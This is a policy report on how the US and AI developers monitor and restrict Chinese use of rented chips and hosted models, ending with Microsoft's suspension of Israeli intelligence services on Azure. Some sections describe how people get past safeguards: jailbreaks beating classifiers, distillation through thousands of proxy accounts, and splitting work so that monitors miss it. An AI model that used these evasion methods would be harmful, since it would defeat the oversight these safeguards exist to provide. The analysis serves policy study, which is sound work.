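A cloud provider knows who signed the contract and which bank account pays the bills, but it may not know who the real customer is. Tan notes that anonymous shell companies can hide a customer's owners and that virtual private networks can hide its location. Buying through an intermediary can also obscure the customer, even when done openly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account to use servers with Nvidia's A100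 and H100 chips, both barred from export to China. It got the access through Yunda Technology. Tan counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese bodies that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

This case also bears on RAND's claim about resale. Passing on rented access may only require sharing an account, so it can be easier than getting a chip past customs, at least for small amounts. But it is also easier to undo, because a provider that discovers the real user can close the account the same day. Nobody can do that with the chips that smugglers have moved to China, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s through 2025, as a median estimate. Large diversions of rented access are also easier for a provider to spot than small ones, since a $28,000 account attracts no attention but few shell companies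 can plausibly sign for $1.2 billion of computing.

The provider can multiply the chip-hours it bills by the chips' top speed to calculate the most operations the tenant could have performed, and therefore the largest model it could have trained. The provider's electricity meters also show roughly how hard the chips are working.

Network traffic can suggest whether chips are training a model or serving one to users. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to combine their results after every step, so data flows between them in regular bursts for weeks, and little of it leaves the building. When the same chips serve a finished model to the public, small groups of them answer separate requests, and the traffic to and from the outside follows users' daily activity. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not its volume or timing.

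The patterns of training and inference are less distinct than they used to be. In a common form of training, the model produces large numbers of answers, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. Much of the work in such a training run is therefore inference.

Research on these checks has relied more on analysis than on trials. CSET (2024), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, advised BIS that the best way to detect someone developing a large model on rented chips was probably to look for tenants whose use exceeded a computing threshold. It warned that a low threshold would flag more models than anyone could review, while a high one would miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. It added that developers are always looking for ways to train with less computing, and can split a job among providers to stay below the threshold.

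Identifying a training run correctly doesn't tell a provider whether the model is dangerous. CSET notes that a model's abilities can change from one round of training to the next, and that many are discovered only after the developer has tested the model extensively or people have started using it. There was also no standard definition of which abilities should cause concern. CSET suggested that BIS might avoid these problems by treating all large models alike and basing scrutiny on who the user is, so that a model from a Chinese company would get more scrutiny than one from a British company.

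The November rule is close to that suggestion because it depends mainly on facts that a provider can establish without reading anything. Its provision on models that others train for Chinese companies requires more. WilmerHale interprets it to mean that companies will have to look into customers further down the chain.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) is more optimistic about monitoring, arguing that providers with chips in US data centres could vet users, then detect and prevent prohibited activities such as very large training runs. This is plausible for very large runs, since one using 15,000 chips is hard to mistake for ordinary web hosting. But this kind of monitoring only works for prohibitions that can be defined by size. A provider monitoring INF Tech's compute use would have had to take the company's word that its work was financial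 and scientific.

Cloud companies would bear most of the cost of checking rentals, and Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that BIS is already stretched by checking hardware exports alone.

### Ninety days on 15,000 chips

The RAND argument centres on the power to shut off a tenant. A calculation for a lease the size of Tencent's Japanese deal helps to show how much that power is worth.

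1. A B200 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training.
2. At that speed, 15,000 of them could perform 3.4 × 10^19 operations a second.
3. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent use, the cluster performs about 1.35 × 10^19 useful operations a second.
4. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds. The total is about 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

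That is slightly more than the abandoned Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 for controlling weights. The table below compares the other reported clusters on the same assumptions. It treats every chip as a B200, which is only approximately right for INF Tech and Moonshot, because their chips are reported only as "Blackwell", the family that includes the B200.

| Tenant | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of the November 2026 threshold |
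|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, in Indonesia | 2,300 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7 |
| Moonshot, in Europe (talks only) | 8,000 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 24 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 45 |
| ByteDance, in Malaysia | 36,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 108 |

(The last column follows from the definition of TPP. A B200 counts for 2,250 trillion operations times 16 bits, or 36,000 TPP, so the threshold of 12 million corresponds to about 330 of them.)

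Suppose the provider ends the lease on day 91. The tenant loses access to the chips, but its model is already finished. If the model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be downloaded over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. The tenant is entitled to its results, so the provider has no reason to stop the download, and it can't recall the file afterwards.

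Ending the lease earlier helps only partly, because developers regularly save copies of the partly trained weights during training in case a machine fails. If the provider cuts off a tenant on day 45, the tenant can take the latest copy and continue training on other chips with about half the work done.

The tenant then needs chips to run its model, but these can be older or slower. According to the Select Committee, Chinese companies already do much of this work on domestic chips.

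The provider can still prevent the tenant's future runs by ending the lease. If Tencent had bought the 15,000 chips, it could have completed four runs of this size a year, or 12 to 16 before replacing the hardware after three or four years. Ending a lease after the first run prevents all the others. Because models quickly lose their value, this gives the provider considerable power that a seller lacks.

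US policy on chip sales already tries to limit the transfer of model weights. According to the law firm Fenwick, the January 2026 policy for selling chips such as the H200 to China requires applicants to verify that neither the buyer nor anyone who rents the chips from it will transfer weights trained on them to users not disclosed to BIS. The condition also bars giving prohibited users remote access to a model trained on the chips. A lease could include the same terms, but in either case the supplier relies on a promise about weights it doesn't hold.

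The November threshold limits how much anyone can train. A Chinese tenant that stays just under it, with 330 B200s, would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. To match Tencent's cluster, it would have to rent from 45 unconnected data centres. But a tenant that already had 15,000 chips could complete the whole training run in the example within the 90 days that existing providers have to obtain a licence.

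### Who can end the lease, and who would want to

When Amazon rents out chips in Virginia, it can cut off a customer's access, and it is subject to American law. The U.S. has less control over a Japanese or Malaysian provider. CSET explained in 2024 that the most obvious legal tool, rules on what "U.S. persons" may support, did not apply to a foreign cloud company unless Americans took part in the sale. It expected some providers to respond by taking Americans off their China sales teams.

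The November rule avoids this problem by applying to the chip wherever it goes, and the industry reacted quickly. Sellers of Nvidia chips told "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to exclude Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying, according to a CNBC story cited in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The warning covered even providers that rented only part of their capacity to Chinese firms, which made it stricter than both the rule and Nvidia's earlier requirement that at least 51 percent of a provider's services go to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia also temporarily stopped server makers from shipping orders to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*.

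Washington can put pressure on foreign cloud providers within days. The pressure works because they want more chips, but any seller can withhold the next shipment. When a foreign cloud company holds the chips, the United States has a seller's leverage over that company and must rely on it to enforce strict terms on the customers who rent them.

Such companies have good reasons not to be strict. Chinese groups have been the biggest clients of Southeast Asian data centres, and one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". A provider in Aolani's position, which has expanded 25-fold for one customer, would risk most of its business by evicting that customer. But losing Chinese customers may hurt providers less than they fear. According to Leon, Asian operators began offering their servers to American customers after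 the rule came out, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by only about 7 percent in a month.

Of RAND's claims, the one about renewals fits the evidence least well. It assumes that leases come up for renewal more often than buyers replace their chips. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, while by RAND's own figure a buyer returns to the market after three or four. On those terms, a seller can bargain more often than a lessor. Shorter leases would restore the lessor's advantage, but customers who expect new restrictions try to avoid them. Reuters reported that in early November 2026, when Chinese companies feared new American curbs, a major Chinese cloud provider discussed locking in foreign capacity and others asked data centres about reservations. Providers have considered the same risk. One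 source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would.

A deeper problem with bargaining over access is that, as Tan puts it, a government can pull the lever only once. The threat to cut off rentals carries weight as long as China is short of chips, as it was in 2026. Tom's Hardware puts that year's supply of Chinese-designed chips at up to 3.5 million and demand at far above 5 million. Once Washington cuts off rentals, it can no longer use the threat, and Chinese companies have a strong reason to switch to domestic chips for good. RAND's opponents make much the same argument about bans on sales.

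### A view of Chinese developers

CSET argued in 2024 that barring US cloud companies from serving Chinese customers would deprive the United States of useful information about Chinese AI. Instead of a ban, the US government could require providers to report how much Chinese customers used controlled chips.

Such reports would be useful even without customer data. If an analyst knew that a tenant had used 15,000 B200s for 90 days, they could calculate that its new model took at most about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, assuming the chips ran at full speed the whole time. They could do this months before the model came out. With a legal order to a US provider, an intelligence agency might learn much more.

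The users whom the agencies most want to watch are unlikely to use clouds that the agencies can monitor. CSET itself expected Chinese organisations with military or intelligence work to avoid foreign clouds, both to protect their data and because Chinese law would mostly forbid them to send such data abroad. Tan suspects that commercial developers also prefer data centres in third countries, because they know that the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. The agencies can then observe only the civilian work of companies that don't mind being watched, and some of these companies publish their models anyway, as Alibaba does with much of the Qwen family.

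There is also little public evidence that Washington has been using the visibility it has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found that estimates of China's computing power varied enormously, and concluded that the US government couldn't know how China used rented chips without some system of customer checks. ChinaTalk hoped that a better estimate existed in secret. Outsiders have to estimate how many chips are available to rent before they can guess at China's share. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s sold between 2022 and 2025, subtracts those that their owners keep for themselves, and arrives at about 9 million that anyone might rent.

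The opposing argument is that the controls exist to keep China from training frontier models on the best American chips, yet Chinese companies have been doing so. Tan reports advocates' view that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but let people use it remotely. In 2024, CSET said the problem was probably small because the gap between the chips available inside and outside China was still small, but warned that demand for foreign clouds might grow if the gap widened. Deals for 36,000 and 100,000 chips suggest that demand did grow.

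Which argument is stronger depends on who owns the data centre. When Tencent rents from a Japanese company, China gets the computing power and American agencies get no special access to the provider's records, so there is little intelligence to offset the loss. When Tencent rents from Oracle, the United States still gives up some of the effect of its chip controls, but it could learn in advance what a leading Chinese developer is building if someone collects the records. Until providers have to report, the United States is certain to weaken its controls but not certain to gain that knowledge.

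The November rule allows for such a bargain. The National Law Review notes that BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could approve a lease on condition that the provider report the tenant's use. But few providers may apply if their suppliers refuse to deal with anyone who has Chinese customers. Six months before the rule, Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent inside the United States. They can still do so unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. If they do, American agencies will be able to see more of Chinese AI development, but the chip controls will do less to slow it.

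## What can a developer see and stop when its model is used abroad?

A company that rents out chips usually can't read the work its customers do on them. A developer that hosts its own model is better placed to do so, because every request and answer passes through machines that it or its cloud partner runs. Developers use this access to check where a customer is, who owns it, who is asking and what they ask for. They may also keep records, investigate and close accounts. But customers can negotiate some of these checks away, and people determined to get in can trick their way past others.

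### Where the customer is, and who owns it

OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where it supports its API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. OpenAI may block or suspend the account of anyone who uses the API elsewhere or offers access to it there. The list includes countries that are not close American allies, such as Afghanistan and Azerbaijan.

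A developer can enforce such a list by checking each request's IP address, which gives a rough location. This stops people who don't hide their location, but a programmer in Shanghai who sends requests through a rented server in Tokyo appears to be in Tokyo. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block API traffic from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea starting July 9, and Caixin Global (2024) reported that Chinese developers who used overseas servers saw no immediate impact. The report came out before the block began, so it is weak evidence of how well the block worked.

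Developers also sell through cloud companies, which may support a different list of countries. In 2024, Microsoft's Azure cloud served OpenAI's models to customers in Hong Kong, which OpenAI itself did not support, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. Anthropic's contract terms for customers who bought its models through Google's cloud included its own country limit (Anthropic, 2024). The limit covers the customer and the customer's users, but Anthropic can't tell from the contract who those users are.

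A country list also doesn't block a Chinese company's office in Singapore, since Singapore is a supported country. Anthropic's written policy closed this gap in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The Decoder reported that the rule also covers customers who reach the models through other companies' cloud services. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

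Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the company finds out who owns a customer. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Kuala Lumpur. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36 percent of the software firm, well under the limit, yet it controls the firm through the holding company. The announcement's wording about control would probably cover this arrangement, but Anthropic would have to know about it to act, and many countries don't publish who ultimately owns or controls a private company.

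OpenAI and Google chose a looser rule. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they served subsidiaries of Chinese groups in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military. OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026) names them as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and describes the sales as legal. OpenAI said that it allows no direct access from inside China but authorises "certain companies" with Chinese owners to use its tools elsewhere. In these cases, then, the developer knew who the customer was and decided to sell. It may even see more than it would under a ban, because a customer that can open an account in its own name has less reason to hide its identity by buying through a reseller.

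### Checking a passport

OpenAI began to verify organisations in April 2025, after announcing that it had removed some accounts from China and North Korea. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that an organisation that wanted the most advanced models had to show a government identity document from a supported country, and that each document could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now also ask for a registered address, a tax or registration number, official business documents and a selfie, and may compare them with public registers. One person can now verify only one account or organisation.

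These checks apply only to certain products and models, and a customer who fails them keeps whatever access it already has. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes still narrower checks, for "a few use cases", in which an outside company, Persona, collects the identity document and selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. None of those items would reveal which company owns its parent company.

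If developers required a passport and a live selfie for every account, mass fraud would become much more expensive. A network of 20,000 false accounts would need something like 20,000 willing people. It would still not be impossible, because people can sell an account after they have verified it. And a verified company may have hundreds of employees who send requests through one account, so the developer knows who registered, not who is typing. (In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.)

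### Filters that read each request

Once a customer has an account, the developer can still refuse particular requests. It trains the model to decline dangerous tasks, and it adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen and intervene if one looks harmful.

Anthropic has described how this works for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and goes only to approved partners. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in certain areas, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* lists cyber-attacks, biology, chemistry and distillation among these areas.

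Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones, so a developer has to choose which mistake it prefers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets past the classifier may then reach only the harmless tasks in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. The margin also blocks legitimate work by honest customers. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the classifier, Anthropic trained a new one that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the new classifier also interrupts more routine coding and debugging.

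The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to such techniques, known as jailbreaks, though by the end of June 2026 it knew of none that unlocked a whole class of dangerous behaviour in Fable 5. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70 percent of the time.

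Outsiders can test filters by typing prompts, which is an advantage over the rules on countries and ownership. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and found them extremely strong. To test an ownership rule, someone would have to set up a company with a hidden Chinese parent and apply for an account.

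The bigger limitation for oversight of a foreign partner is that the listed areas don't include surveillance. They are areas where the request itself tends to reveal the danger, as a request for a working software exploit does. A classifier built for them would not be designed to stop the ministry in the earlier example, which began by translating embassy mail and went on to translate exiles' letters.

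### Thirty days of records, with exceptions

Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. In one common attack, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. People running an espionage campaign may divide the work into small tasks that each look like ordinary programming. A classifier that reads one request and then discards it can't detect either pattern.

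Many business customers had nonetheless obtained zero data retention, under which the provider deletes requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic withdrew this option for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of retention on every platform that offers the models. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default. Automated systems scan them, and a small group of approved reviewers may read what the systems flag. Each review is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The system deletes the conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

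The requirement also applies to customers who come through another company's cloud. A customer of Amazon's Bedrock service has to change a setting and explicitly tell AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to retain data and share it with the model's developer. Otherwise Bedrock lists Fable 5 as unavailable. According to Anthropic's own page, however, the retained data stays in AWS.

Customers objected, especially banks and others in regulated industries, whose rules often restrict who may see client information. Within a few months Anthropic had designed an alternative with more than 100 of them, including some in the public sector. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out what they can choose:

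- The customer can store the records in its own cloud account.
- It can encrypt them with keys that it controls.
- It can have automated systems do all of Anthropic's reviewing. These look for patterns over a rolling period and send warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do.

Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models for their internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 9, 2026, describes this arrangement as temporary and says Anthropic can withdraw it. The arrangement doesn't cover the Mythos models. Under zero retention, the live classifiers still run and Anthropic can still enforce its rules.

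The new design suits a bank, which mainly worries that a thief will steal an employee's login or that an AI agent will do something nobody asked for. In either case, the bank wants to know and will act. But if the ministry chose the same options, a warning about its own surveillance would go to the ministry. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic would receive a copy. Under OpenAI's comparable design, OpenAI learns the type of alert and can use it to decide whether to act, but a customer that had done what the alert suggests would have little reason to share the text behind it.

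If a customer holds the encryption keys, the developer can still run automated checks on a request while the model processes it, because the text must be readable at that point. The keys protect the stored copy, so an investigator who becomes suspicious weeks later can open the old records only if the customer agrees.

Even the strict version of the 30-day rule has a gap when a partner's use changes slowly. The ministry took a year to move from using the model on treaties to using it on exiles. If nothing triggered a flag in that time, the system would have deleted the records from the early months, and a reviewer could not compare the ministry's current use with its early use.

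### Sixteen million exchanges

The fullest public account of a developer tracing forbidden users is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic alleges that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers.

| Company | Exchanges | What it collected | How Anthropic traced it |
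|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning; grades for other models' answers; inoffensive rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Matching traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image understanding | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
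| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools by AI agents | Metadata and infrastructure, with timings that fitted the company's published product plans |

The sixteen million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but 670 requests over a month would be about 22 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. The prompts looked ordinary too. Anthropic's example asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, as many real analysts might. That prompt became suspicious when close variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

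The average number of exchanges per account differed between the companies. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so each handled between 3,400 and 17,000 on average. That leaves more than 23,000 accounts for the other two companies, with fewer than 600 exchanges each on average. A limit on each account's volume might therefore have caught Moonshot, but a limit low enough to catch the other two would have annoyed a great many paying customers.

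So the detection depended on linking accounts. A developer can find some links, such as shared payment cards and internet addresses, without keeping the text of requests. Other links require keeping the text, because the developer has to compare prompts to notice that hundreds of accounts are sending versions of the same one. A company that deletes every request immediately would have to compare requests as they arrive, or rely on billing and network records.

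The accounts came through commercial proxy services, which buy access in bulk and resell it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. It spread this traffic across Anthropic's service and other companies' clouds, so no single company saw all of it. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

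Suspending an account works much better against an honest customer than against one that spreads its use across many accounts. A foreign ministry with one contract, one billing address and software built around one model loses a lot when a developer closes its account, while a proxy service with 20,000 accounts loses a small fraction of a percent of its capacity when one is closed.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shows that a developer can watch such a campaign closely, and it suggests that Anthropic detected the campaign well before the traffic ended. Anthropic doesn't say, however, when it first noticed MiniMax or how many of the 13 million exchanges came afterwards. Closing the accounts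 doesn't recover the answers MiniMax had already collected, just as cutting off access to rented chips doesn't recover the weights trained on them.

Smaller distillation campaigns may be nearly undetectable. At the average rate per account in Anthropic's figures, the researchers mentioned earlier who made highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples would have needed two accounts. They started from models that were already good and chose their examples carefully, and a company that wants broad improvement probably needs far more examples. But a distiller who wants a narrow skill might avoid creating any pattern that a developer could reasonably look for.

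### What the counts leave out

The House Select Committee on the CCP collected several reports of similar detections by other developers. OpenAI said in February 2026 that most of the adversarial distillation it had seen appeared to come from China, and that DeepSeek had used other companies' routers to hide the source of its requests. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to extract Gemini's reasoning.

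Developers also publish threat reports about other kinds of misuse. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI's cases include a crime network that apparently operated from Cambodia and a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator. OpenAI also closed accounts that were linked to the Chinese government and whose users wanted help designing systems to monitor social media.

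These reports show that developers can catch some forbidden users and trace them, sometimes to named people, but they don't show what share of these users developers catch. Anthropic reported finding 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That would be 96 percent of the total if 25,000 fraudulent accounts had been doing the same work on Claude, but 10 percent if there had been 240,000. A rise in the count from one year to the next could mean more fraud or better detection.

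The company that counts the exchanges also sells the service, so it has reason to show governments that it is vigilant and some reason not to publish an estimate of how much it misses. It may also have policy aims. Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for chip controls, saying that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges doesn't show whether that is true. Measuring how much distillation helped would require comparing a model trained with the copied answers to the same model trained without them.

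One way to estimate how much a developer misses is to have two teams search the same traffic separately. Suppose one team finds 1,000 fraudulent accounts, the other finds 500, and 250 are on both lists. The first team has found half of the second team's accounts, which suggests that it has found about half of all fraudulent accounts and that the total is roughly 2,000. The estimate will be too low if some accounts are hard for both teams to find, which is likely if they are well hidden. The method also fails if the teams share clues. Anthropic says that it exchanges technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies, which helps them catch more accounts but makes their lists less useful for this kind of estimate.

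An auditor could also plant test customers. With the agreement of the developer's management, it might open 100 accounts for companies that break the ownership rule, use them as a real customer would, and count how many the developer's staff find within six months. The share not found would directly measure how often the staff miss such companies, at least when they are disguised as well as the auditor's.

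Without such a test, the black market offers a rough outside check. The House committee examined what buyers in China could get and found a busy trade. Public code for relaying requests to American models has about 11,000 copies and modified versions. One reseller, CloseAI, says its customers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading universities, and advertises distillation as a use. Another, BianXie AI, appears to use accounts tied to American universities. Anthropic had said in February 2026 that it had tightened its checks on educational accounts. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, the top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions, at a fraction of Anthropic's price.

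A third operator, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of API use a day, according to the committee. If an exchange costs between 5 and 10 cents, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's disclosure would have cost between $0.8 million and $1.6 million, or about one or two days of Chatfire's business. Chatfire's total may include use of models that are open to anyone, and it comes from a committee that was arguing for tougher controls. Even so, a trade of this size suggests that regional restrictions don't keep out most determined Chinese users. The restrictions do make access slower, less reliable and riskier, because buyers' requests pass through a stranger's server and their accounts may disappear suddenly.

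### When the user is allowed and the use may not be

All of this concerns people who shouldn't have an account. Identifying them is hard but well defined, because a Chinese AI company either is or isn't behind an account, and evidence such as a shared payment card or an internet address can help show which. A government that leases AI to a partner abroad usually worries instead that a legitimate customer will use the model in a way it agreed not to.

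In the published cases, the user's identity was important evidence of what the requests were for. DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which a schoolbook publisher might also request. Anthropic concluded that DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. This is plausible largely because DeepSeek is an AI company subject to Chinese censorship. Similarly, an advertising agency or a secret police force could use a system to monitor social media, and OpenAI was suspicious of one partly because of a link to the Chinese government.

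Once a partner is permitted, knowing its identity no longer helps a developer detect misuse. A ministry can use the same account to translate its embassy's mail and an exile's letter. A reviewer who opened the second request might find a page about a cousin's wedding. To judge whether the ministry was breaking its contract, the reviewer would need facts that aren't in the conversation: how the ministry got the letter, whether a court had approved the interception, who the writer was and what would happen to the translation.

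A later request, such as asking for a list of people who plan to attend a protest, might reveal the ministry's purpose. But the ministry could avoid this by using the model only to translate the letters and having its own analysts, or a model whose weights it had downloaded, draw up the list.

A developer could sell the ministry a narrower service, such as a translation tool that accepts only documents with an embassy reference number. Monitoring would then require less judgement, but the ministry would lose most of what makes a general model worth leasing. The developer could also write a right of inspection into the contract, so that someone could visit and ask where the documents came from. A ministry with secrets to protect is likely to resist both measures, and it has better reasons than most customers to ask for zero data retention and its own encryption keys.

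## Have providers enforced their terms against foreign governments?

An Israeli case resembles that of the fictional ministry that moves from translating embassy mail to reading exiles' letters. From 2022 an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, although Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the services involved. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* calls this perhaps the first time since the Gaza war began that a major US technology company had revoked the Israeli army's access to any product.

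### What the unit stored, and who knew

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. The fullest account of its use of Azure is +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

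According to their report, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Sariel wanted to keep those of millions of Palestinians. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said the unit used the calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing attacks in advance.

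By July 2025 Microsoft held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders can't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. Video or ordinary backups could fill the same space, so outsiders can't identify surveillance from the size of an account alone.

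People at Microsoft had clues to what the data was besides its size. Its engineers were in daily contact with the unit, and some had served in it. One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but knew that the unit had run out of room for audio files, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft told the reporters that it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found seven weeks later.

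### Why the first review found nothing

According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the Associated Press (AP) had reported months earlier, in February 2025, that Israel's military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. The AP also reported that internal Microsoft data already tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

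Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find further facts, with dozens of employees interviewed and documents read. On May 15, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies supply. IHRB attributes the result partly to the best-informed employees having told the reviewers the least.

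The joint investigation came out on August 6, and on August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, for a second review. They also worked without opening anything the ministry had stored. According to Smith (2025), *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, they examined records including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Evidence in these records about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting.

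Both reviews relied on employees and company documents, and neither read the customer's data, but they reached different results. A likely reason is that the second team knew what to look for. The reporters had supplied a unit, a country and a type of file, and Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise". A reviewer who knows that intercepted calls may be stored in a Dutch data centre can look up who pays for the storage there instead of depending on an Israeli sales team to be candid about whether a customer has done anything wrong. Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources outside the company had information Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments.

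Microsoft could therefore confirm a specific suspicion from business records, but it had not found the problem through them in the first place. It acted 50 days after the August report, about seven months after AP's report, and some three years after the unit reportedly began storing calls.

### What Microsoft switched off, and where the data went

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft president Brad Smith didn't name the unit, though the Guardian and others identified it as Unit 8200. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft wouldn't answer when AP asked how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

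Microsoft in effect suspended service on reasonable suspicion and left it to the ministry to clear itself. It did not publicly claim to have proved what was in the files and, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A supplier that has promised not to read a customer's data probably has to work this way, since it can rarely prove misuse by itself. But an innocent intelligence agency would have to disclose secrets to regain access.

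By then the unit had apparently moved its data, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Dutch data centre. It did so hastily after the August report, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Sources told the Guardian that the data might be going to Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to questions about it. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites unnamed military officials who said the unit had expected the cut-off, had backed up its data and had suffered no operational damage. They would probably deny damage even if there had been some, but the reported transfer supports their claim about the backup.

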